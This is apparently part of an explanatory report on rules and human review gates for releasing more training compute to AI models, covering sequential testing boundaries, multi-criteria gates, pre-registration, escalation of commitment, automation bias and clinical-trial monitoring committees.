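Adding questions until the interval clears the threshold makes a false trigger more likely, because the results are tested repeatedly. Clinical trials control this risk with group-sequential designs. Researchers divide the trial into a planned number of stages and require stronger evidence at each stage than a single test would need, which keeps the total chance of a false positive within a fixed limit.

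*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) names the two standard families of boundary, Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming. The Pocock boundary requires the same number of standard errors at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict early on and almost as lenient as a single test at the end. The table gives approximate scores for a 400-question test with an 80% threshold, using the standard values for five equally spaced looks and a total error of 5%.

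| Questions so far | Pocock: standard errors above 80% | Pocock: score needed | O'Brien–Fleming: standard errors above 80% | O'Brien–Fleming: score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.12 | 89.5% | 3.92 | 97.5% |
| 160 | 2.12 | 86.7% | 2.77 | 88.8% |
| 240 | 2.12 | 85.5% | 2.26 | 85.8% |
| 320 | 2.12 | 84.7% | 1.96 | 84.4% |
| 400 | 2.12 | 84.2% | 1.75 | 83.5% |

A single look after 400 questions would require 1.64 standard errors, or about 83.3%. Pocock's design uses about 1.7 of the 5 percentage points of error at the first look, while O'Brien and Fleming's uses less than 0.01. A model with a true ability of 90% would pass Pocock's first look more than half the time, saving the laboratory 320 questions when it did, but would pass O'Brien and Fleming's only about 1% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary therefore suits a large or irreversible release, where an early mistake is worse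 than a longer test.

If testers can't fix in advance when they will check the results, they can use an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the total allowed false-positive risk they may have used by each point in data collection. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) notes that these functions control the error but are rules of thumb, so another schedule may need less data.

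*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's design to existing results for 206 models that process images and text. In one experiment, a new model could replace the old one only if it was at least 2 points better with 95% confidence. Testing stopped once the data showed this or made it unlikely, which took 63% of the examples on average. In another, testers dropped models that scored below 60 points and stopped testing the rest once their scores were precise enough. This took 30% of the full sample, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule.

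The design slightly reduces the chance of detecting a real difference, and the stopping point can vary between runs. Arviv and colleagues also didn't correct for comparing many models at once. In simulations with 20 models, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found that a Pocock design reached its ranking goal in 56% of runs, compared with 99% for the paper's own anytime-valid method, which lets testers check the results whenever they like. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, say that existing sequential methods either need a rigid schedule or can lose a lot of statistical power. Their alternative stops early if the data so far make it likely enough that the full test would have passed.

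All these methods assume that the system being tested stays the same, but the laboratory's checkpoints are different models. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets an error budget for AI systems that analyse data, such as the results of drug studies, and that their developers keep updating. Each update must pass a test on simulated data before it goes into use. Each test has its own budget for the chance of approving a bad update, and the budgets for all future updates add up to less than 0.5%, however many there are. Each update could, for example, get half the budget of the one before. The paper aims for an error rate of 5% per decision, so it holds approved versions to 4.52% to leave room for the 0.5% chance of approving a bad one.

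*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a gate that determines whether an AI agent may retain a modification to itself. The gate uses a lower bound for the gain and upper bounds for two kinds of harm, and it divides an error budget between the criteria. The bounds widen as the number of candidate modifications grows, which guards against the winner's curse.

### Requiring every criterion instead of an average

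Suppose a laboratory uses three independent criteria, each of which passes 20% of bad candidates and 90% of good ones.

| Rule | Bad candidates that pass | Good candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of the three | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.8% (0.2³) | 72.9% (0.9³) |

The all-must-pass rule lets through one in 125 bad candidates but rejects more than a quarter of good ones. With ten such criteria, it would reject about 65% of good candidates. *EnterpriseVal* therefore recommends including only metrics whose failure would cause material harm.

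Correlated metrics protect less because one cause can make them all wrong. Suppose each of three criteria passes 20% of bad candidates, including the same 10% whose scores are all raised above the thresholds by leaked answers. If the remaining errors are independent, about 10.1% of bad candidates pass all three, nearly 13 times the 0.8% that would pass if all errors were independent. Three coding benchmarks built from the same public projects could fail this way. A coding test, a security review and a trial with users are less likely to share an error.

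A weighted average lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. With equal weights, scores of 95%, 95% and 50% average 80%, so a candidate that fails half of its safety tests could still qualify for the larger budget.

In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026), Alsayed combines four measures of fairness and stability into one weighted score and assigns each system a deployment state. In a test on face-recognition data, one retraining method raised the score from 0.48 to 0.71 and moved the system from "escalated governance" to "restricted" deployment. But the system's false-negative rate still differed by 42 percentage points between demographic groups. A rule that required every measure to pass, with a 10-point limit on that gap, would have blocked the move. Alsayed set the weights by judgement and left tests of other weights to future work. He intended the states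 to support human decisions rather than replace them.

A weighted average is more useful for ranking candidates that have already passed, but the choice of weights can decide the winner. In *EnterpriseVal*'s pilot, Llama 4 beat Gemini 2.5 2.59 to 2.45 with equal weights. Gemini won 2.62 to 2.37 when accurate citations and avoiding invented claims were given more weight.

### EnterpriseVal and other gate frameworks from 2026

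Under *EnterpriseVal*, published in September 2026, a company sets two thresholds for each metric before anyone sees the results. The company rejects the system if the cautious end of any metric's interval misses the outer threshold. It may scale the system only if every metric meets its inner threshold. Any other result allows only conditional deployment.

The framework was piloted at a global bank but not fully validated. The bank recorded no sample sizes, intervals or measures of agreement between graders, so the published results apply the rule to the scores alone. For drafting credit memos, both models reached the top category on every metric except one. Gemini found 80% of the credit policy breaches, but the inner threshold required more than 80%.

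If the bank had graded 100 such items, the 95% interval around 80% would have run from about 71% to 87%. That range includes both the outer threshold of 75% and the inner threshold, so the bank would have had to grade more items before deciding. The pilot also showed that one metric's inner threshold was looser than its outer one, a mistake that is easier to fix before funding depends on the thresholds.

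The paper predicts that, compared with any weighted average, an all-must-pass rule will lead to fewer approvals that the company later reverses but more conditional approvals. Nobody has tested this yet.

Another framework, *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), combines five gates with a weighted average to decide whether to automate a job. The first gate requires a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four limit the loss of expert knowledge, the loss of resilience, regulatory exposure and damage to trust, each scored from 0 to 1. Each risk must score below 0.70, and the weighted average of the four must be below 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on all four risks would therefore pass those four gates but fail on the average. The average only makes the rule stricter, because a job that fails any gate is rejected even if its average is low.

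*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes three gates at every stage of a model's life. They cover performance and safety metrics, legal and procedural duties, and limits on carbon and water use.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that runs automatically when developers merge new code into an AI application. It checks five measures, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%, and called for a rollback twice. One measure is how fully answers cite their sources, which usually ranges from 88% to 95%. Its threshold was set below that range to separate the two rollback cases from normal variation, so those cases are weak evidence that the threshold would catch a new kind of failure.

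| Framework | How it combines criteria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *EnterpriseVal* | All must pass, with two thresholds per metric | Pilot in one bank, without recorded intervals |
| Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | Five gates, then a weighted average | Invented job profiles; a study of past decisions has no results yet |
| Catapang | Three kinds of gate at each stage | Worked examples and a plan for testing; no results |
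| Alsayed | Weighted average | Illustration on face-recognition data |
| *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* | Five measures | Use on one application |

None of this evidence compares an organisation's later losses with and without the gate.

### Limiting the size and timing of each step

Even a well-designed test will sometimes be wrong, so an organisation can also limit what one result releases. If each pass raises the training budget by half instead of quadrupling it, a false trigger wastes at most half the current budget instead of three times that budget. Reaching 64 times the original budget then takes 11 passes instead of three, so a model that warrants a much larger budget must go through more tests to get it. Small steps also don't stop a feedback loop, so the rule needs a cap on the total, like the maximum an operator sets for an autoscaler.

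A waiting period can catch problems as well as slow spending if the laboratory must finish the larger run, test the result and check for harm before the next increase. It should be long enough for the slowest important evidence to arrive. For example, if users take a month to notice a fault, a one-week wait is too short to reveal it.

Requiring a higher score for an increase than for a cut makes a budget change less often because of noise. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly 80%, and the laboratory raises the budget at 80% or above and cuts it below 80%. On a 100-question test, the model has a 56% chance of an increase and a 44% chance of a cut. If the laboratory requires 87% for an increase and cuts only below 73%, the budget stays the same about 92% of the time. The drawback is that correction is slower, because a model whose true ability has fallen to 75% would have only a 28% chance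 of a cut at each test.

An expiry date makes people reconsider a rule whose assumptions may have changed. Amazon's commitment to OpenAI had one. *EnterpriseVal* requires a new evaluation after any change to the model, prompts, tools or human review. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues use a forecast to set the date. If a job's regulatory risk is 0.62 and rises by 0.05 a year, it will be 0.77 after three years, above the 0.70 limit. The company may automate the job now but must reassess it within three years. This date depends on an expert's guess at the rate of increase, and may be wrong if the guess is.

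Steps that can't be undone need stronger evidence. Let p be the probability that a model truly meets the standard, G the gain from a correct release and L the loss from a wrong one. A release is worthwhile on average only if

pG ≥ (1 − p)L, or p ≥ L / (L + G)

If a trial is easy to reverse and L equals G, a probability of 50% is enough. The required probability rises to 90% if the loss from a wrong release would be nine times the gain from a correct one, and to 99% if it would be 99 times the gain. On a 400-question test with an 80% standard, a model would need to score roughly 80%, 82.6% and 84.7% respectively to reach these probabilities, assuming the laboratory has no other information about it. L is often the hardest number to estimate, particularly for harm to people outside the company.

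### Held-out tests and rules registered in advance

A held-out test uses questions that played no part in training the model or choosing the threshold. *READY or Not* (2026) applies this to AI agents that handle some cases alone. It chooses a threshold on one set of cases, with a 5-point safety margin, and freezes it. It then uses a separate set of 375 cases to calculate a 95% lower bound for the agent's success on the accepted cases. The bound doesn't cover the other cases in that set, for which the method relies on an assumption.

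Held-out questions become less reliable with reuse. If a team sees its score, changes the model and takes the same test again, it gradually fits the model to the test. A rule that allows ten attempts needs fresh questions each time, or at least a limit on how much the team learns from each result.

Registering a rule in advance prevents a team from choosing a threshold to suit its results. *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (Kumaresan, 2026) tested a registered rule for deciding whether to build a resource-intensive search program. Kumaresan skips the search if the best simple one-step method achieves at least 90% of the largest gain from any low-resource method tried.

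In one project the ratio was about 1, so Kumaresan didn't build the program. The check took 50 to 70 GPU-hours, while the search would have taken an estimated 400 or more. But he never ran the search, so nobody knows whether it would have done better. The denominator includes only methods that use little compute, so the ratio can be 1 even if a compute-intensive search would find a much larger gain. The evidence comes from two cases in one laboratory, and Kumaresan describes 90% as a convention.

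Registration also fails if people can quietly replace the rule. *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (2026) discloses such a case. A protocol signed on 11 August specified one way of selecting a method, but the 9 September analysis used another, and the reviewed records contained no amendment from the time that explained the change. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the new rule was set before the relevant results were known. *EnterpriseVal* requires a signed, numbered version of the thresholds and a record of any change made after people have seen the results.

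### The 80% rule after these changes

Suppose the laboratory rewrites its rule and registers it before training begins:

- Each checkpoint takes a fresh held-out test of 400 questions, with a fixed harness, token budget and number of attempts.
- The laboratory tests at most ten checkpoints and shares a 5% error budget equally between them. At 0.5% each, a model needs 341 correct answers, or 85.25%.
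- The model must also pass a separate safety test.
- Each pass doubles the budget, up to eight times the original, and the laboratory must test the larger model before the next increase.
- If a later score falls below 80%, the budget for the next run returns to its previous level.
- The rule expires after a year, or sooner if the test changes.

The table compares the two rules, leaving out the safety test.

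| | Original rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed | 80 of 100 | 341 of 400 |
| True ability 76%: chance of a false trigger over ten checkpoints | About 90% | Below 0.1% |
| True ability just below 80%: the same chance | Almost 100% | About 4% |
| True ability 85%: chance of passing one test | 93% | 48% |
| True ability 88%: chance of passing one test | 99% | 96% |
| Budget after five passes | 1,024 times the original | 8 times the original |

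The new rule almost eliminates false triggers for the 76% model, but an 85% model now fails about half its tests. Ten checkpoints also require 4,000 questions instead of 1,000. If the safety test passes 90% of good models and its errors are independent, the 88% model has about an 86% chance of passing both tests.

Only the cap guarantees an end to the increases. Once the budget reaches eight times the original, people must decide whether to increase it further. The laboratory might also require each doubling to improve the score by at least 2 points, but the test couldn't reliably detect such a gain. With 400 questions per model and scores around 85%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

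## Whether human review gates decide better than the rule

The laboratory's revised rule stops releasing compute at eight times the original budget, and people decide what happens next. Many organisations would involve people earlier, by having a committee approve every increase. A committee can consider evidence that the score leaves out, but its members may want the larger run for their own reasons, or may just follow the score.

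### People who chose the project

The best-known evidence against leaving such decisions to people is Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. About half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that someone else had chosen. Each student then saw five years of invented results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the divisions.

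The students whose own choice had turned out badly put the most money into it, an average of 64.8% of the $20 million, or about $13 million, according to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993). Those whose own choice had turned out well gave it 46.0%, or $9.2 million. Staw called this pattern escalation of commitment.

Later experiments have often failed to reproduce Staw's result. Armstrong and colleagues used his figures but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. They also cite a replication by Singer and Singer, who tested only people whose own choice had done badly. The table shows how much of the $20 million people put into the division they had chosen.

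| Experiment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Singer and Singer | 46% | Not tested |
| Armstrong and colleagues, average of seven comparisons | 54.1% | 55.2% |

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's original scenario to a sample 50% larger than his. The 365 participants whose answers they analysed put somewhat more money into successful projects than unsuccessful ones, and who had chosen the project made no detectable difference. Staw had asked participants to justify their first choice, which might have made them more attached to it, but Białek and colleagues did not.

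Other results are mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's replication database lists one failed replication and one with mixed results.

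Even a strong effect would not prove that people were wasting money. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students couldn't tell which division would earn more in future, so either choice was defensible. Real cases can be as hard to judge. US government support for the insurer AIG grew from $85 billion to $172 billion as new problems appeared, although federal auditors thought repayment was very uncertain. The government eventually recovered its money and made a profit.

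Escalation of commitment is therefore a risk at a review gate, though it may not occur. A releasing trigger gives some protection, because a bad score releases nothing. A gate removes that protection if the committee is allowed to approve a larger run after a failed test. The simplest precaution is to give the second decision to someone who didn't make the first. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it.

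### Formulas against experts

Even reviewers with no stake in a project may judge less accurately than a formula. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared the accuracy of experts' predictions with that of a statistical formula or another fixed procedure. In a typical study, the experts predicted an outcome such as a diagnosis or a student's grades.

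On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the experts'. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, so extra information can make a decision worse if people give it too much weight.

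However, most of the formulas came from data on many past cases with known outcomes. The laboratory's 80% threshold is a round number that someone picked without such data, and the laboratory may have trained only a few models that reached it. The meta-analysis supports replacing judgement with a tested formula, which is a much stronger alternative than an untested threshold. The advantage of formulas also varies by field. In the few direct comparisons of diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement, the rules were rarely better, and many of the differences arose because the rules and the doctors used different thresholds for calling a patient ill.

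The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, described one clear exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that the test answers leaked onto the internet should ignore the rule.

People who can overrule a rule make too many exceptions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test increased the time new employees stayed by about 15%. Managers could overrule its recommendations, but the hires of managers who overruled it more often left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on good private information, their hires should have stayed longer.

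### Reviewers who defer to the number

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a recommendation they should reject. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
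|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The radiologists could see the X-rays, so they had the information they needed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found a similar effect in a flight simulation. Participants without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while those whose aid failed to mention these events responded correctly to 59%. The aid had worked well on most other events, so participants who had it had stopped checking the instruments as carefully.

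A committee that reads "84%, threshold met" at the top of a report faces the same temptation, and a heavy workload probably makes it worse. At the software company that aimed to double its output, the typical reviewer came to approve twice as many code changes without comment. One remedy is to have reviewers examine the other evidence and write down a provisional decision before they see the score. They can change their minds afterwards, but the record will show whether the score alone persuaded them.

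People don't always defer to algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. A committee might therefore trust a benchmark too much until its first embarrassing failure and too little afterwards.

### How good a reviewer has to be

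A simple calculation shows how much judgement a gate needs in order to pay for itself. Suppose a metric trigger would release money, and let q be the chance that the release would be a mistake. A mistaken release loses L and a good one gains G. The reviewer blocks a share s of the mistaken releases and a share e of the good ones. The average benefit of adding the reviewer is then

qsL − (1 − q)eG

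Suppose q is 20%, and L and G are both $10 million. A reviewer who blocks 60% of the mistakes and 10% of the good releases saves an average of $1.2 million per decision and costs $0.8 million, for a net benefit of $0.4 million. A reviewer who blocks 10% of both saves $0.2 million and costs $0.8 million, so the laboratory would be better off without the gate. These figures leave out the reviewers' time and the cost of delay.

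If a reviewer can't tell good releases from bad ones, s equals e, and the gate helps only if qL exceeds (1 − q)G, which means the average release loses money. The laboratory should then raise the threshold or stop releasing money. A longer test or a higher threshold might also block 60% of the mistakes for less than a committee costs. The case for a gate is therefore strongest when reviewers know something that no affordable test would measure.

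### How clinical trials combine a boundary with a committee

Large clinical trials often combine a statistical rule with a data monitoring committee, which usually consists of several doctors and at least one statistician who have no financial interest in the treatment and don't work on the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance describes how these committees operate.

Before the trial starts, a written charter sets out when the committee will meet and which statistical boundaries it will use. At each meeting, a statistician independent of the sponsor presents the results by treatment group. The sponsor, which is often the drug's manufacturer, doesn't see this comparison, and neither do the doctors treating the patients. The committee discusses it in a closed session and then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but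 if it ignored a safety warning, it would have to explain why to regulators and ethics boards.

The committee treats the boundaries (usually group-sequential ones, which allow repeated looks at the data) as guidance. It also considers side effects, data quality, results from other trials and whether a large early effect is medically plausible.

The CHARM programme tested the drug candesartan in 7,599 patients with heart failure. *The data monitoring experience in the CHARM program* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) describes an interim analysis in which the drug appeared to reduce deaths by enough to meet the guideline for stopping, but the monitoring committee recommended continuing. By the end, the reduction in deaths was about 9%, with a p-value of 0.055, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An automatic rule would have stopped the trial with a much larger estimate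 of the benefit, which was probably too high because of the satisficer's curse.

Reviewers can also stop a trial that the rule would allow to continue. In 2004, the US National Institutes of Health ended a Women's Health Initiative trial of oestrogen in more than 10,000 women about a year early, although the results had not crossed a stopping boundary. The trial's monitoring board was divided over whether to continue. The institutes decided that an increased risk of stroke was unacceptable in healthy women when the treatment was not preventing heart disease.

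These cases show that people can have good reasons to overrule a boundary, but not that they usually do so correctly. Statisticians are more likely to write about a committee that turned out to be right to wait. Continuing also carries a risk, because if candesartan had been as good as it first appeared, patients on the placebo would have died while the committee waited.

An AI laboratory could copy much of this arrangement. A small group from outside the project could see results that the development team doesn't, such as scores on a secret set of questions. It could also check for leaked answers and judge whether a sudden jump in scores is plausible. It would be harder to copy the trial committee's advantage of seeing the outcomes that matter, deaths and strokes, because a benchmark score is only a stand-in for usefulness or safety.

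### Milestone reviews that seldom refuse

Large public programmes have used review gates for decades, and audits of them are less encouraging. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined one such arrangement, the award-fee contract, in *DOD Has Paid Billions in Award and Incentive Fees Regardless of Acquisition Outcomes* (2005). Under these contracts, officials at the US Department of Defense regularly assess a contractor's work and decide how much of an extra fee to pay.

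GAO estimated that the department had paid about $8 billion in award fees on the contracts it studied. The median contractor received about 90% of the available fee, and some of the money went to programmes that were years late and far over budget. About half of the contracts gave the contractor at least one more chance to earn a fee it had missed. The problem arose partly because officials often rated things like how responsive the contractor's managers were, instead of whether the weapon worked and arrived on time.

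These officials could withhold money but seldom withheld much. They worked with the contractors every day, and a low rating could start a dispute or amount to admitting that their own programme was in trouble. Some contractors were paid well even though their programmes had poor results, which suggests that the reviews were lax. A 90% payment rate alone is weaker evidence, because most contractors might deserve the money.

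Another GAO report, *Capturing Design and Manufacturing Knowledge Early Improves Acquisition Outcomes* (2002), suggests that a fixed number can strengthen a review. GAO recommends that a weapons programme have at least 90% of its engineering drawings ready by its critical design review, when it commits to building working models. Programmes that went ahead with far fewer, including the F-22 fighter, later had serious delays and cost increases. The people at those reviews could see that drawings were missing and still let the programmes continue. Requiring 90% would have made it harder to do so without a written exception.

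### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long written them. OpenAI has proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run may continue. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward, so the model can gain new abilities, including dangerous ones, during the run.

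Requiring a safety case would reverse the usual default under a restricting trigger, where training continues unless a test shows that the model has reached a dangerous level. Training would instead stop unless someone could show that continuing is safe. If a test found no dangerous ability, the developer would still have to argue that the test would have found one if it existed.

By the middle of a run, the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and the people writing the safety case may be the ones who argued for the run. Staw's experiment suggests that they could favour continuing for that reason, although the failed replications make this less certain. A company can reduce the pressure to continue by agreeing before the run starts what the safety case must show at each stage.

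A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the dangers but did not. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as a way to confirm this. Haddon-Cave also criticised the outside company that served as independent adviser. Hiring an outsider was not enough, because nobody tried to prove the safety case wrong.

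OpenAI's leadership can already stop the company's runs, and OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August. A proposal doesn't bind anyone until OpenAI adopts it or a government requires it. Even then, if the same leadership approved the safety case, the requirement would improve the record of the decision but wouldn't make the decision independent.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei also promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

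An embedded evaluator could learn things that a benchmark score doesn't show, such as how many checkpoints a team tested before reporting one, or how hard it tried to draw out a dangerous ability. METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic, which included staff interviews and internal data, gives some idea of how valuable such access is.

Access doesn't give evaluators authority over decisions, though. At Anthropic, management still judges the risk assessments, and it chose the delays announced in November. Both companies' pledges to host evaluators are voluntary, so either company can withdraw access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften its criticism.

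An evaluator without a veto can still influence a decision if it is allowed to publish its objections. METR, however, needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A stronger arrangement would guarantee in advance the evaluator's right to publish a short statement without confidential details, such as "we advised against continuing this run". Such statements would reveal little that the company wants to keep secret, and they would let outsiders count how often management overruled the advice.

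### A gate for the laboratory

Suppose the laboratory adds a committee to its revised rule. The committee's three members, who won't use the extra compute, review each proposed increase. They see the safety results, any signs of leaked answers and the number of checkpoints tested, and write a provisional decision before seeing the score. The budget stays the same unless they agree to raise it, so a missed meeting can't release more compute.

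If the committee rejects an increase after a passing score or approves one after a failing score, it has to state in writing which piece of evidence outweighed the score. An increase after a failing score should also need a higher level of approval, because it removes the protection that the threshold was meant to give. Requiring a written reason makes it harder to overrule a score on a vague feeling, but it shouldn't exclude every doubt that people can't yet measure. The committee could give a doubt like the testers' unease about the GPT-4o update a limited effect, such as delaying a release for a week while someone designs a test.

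The record also lets the laboratory test whether the committee decides better than the score, by listing the cases in which they disagreed and checking later which was right. Even 20 disagreements may not settle the question, because a committee that decided by coin toss would be right in 13 or more of them about 13% of the time, and in 15 or more about 2% of the time. A laboratory that makes only a few such decisions a year might need a decade to collect 20 disagreements, so it would do better to pool its records with other laboratories or let the committee practise on past runs whose outcomes its members don't know.

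When the committee rejects an increase, nobody learns what the larger run would have produced. The laboratory could continue a random sample of the rejected runs on a small extra budget, as *DataDecide* trained every data recipe instead of only the early leaders. It should leave out any run that the committee rejected as dangerous, so it will have the least evidence about the committee's judgement on safety.
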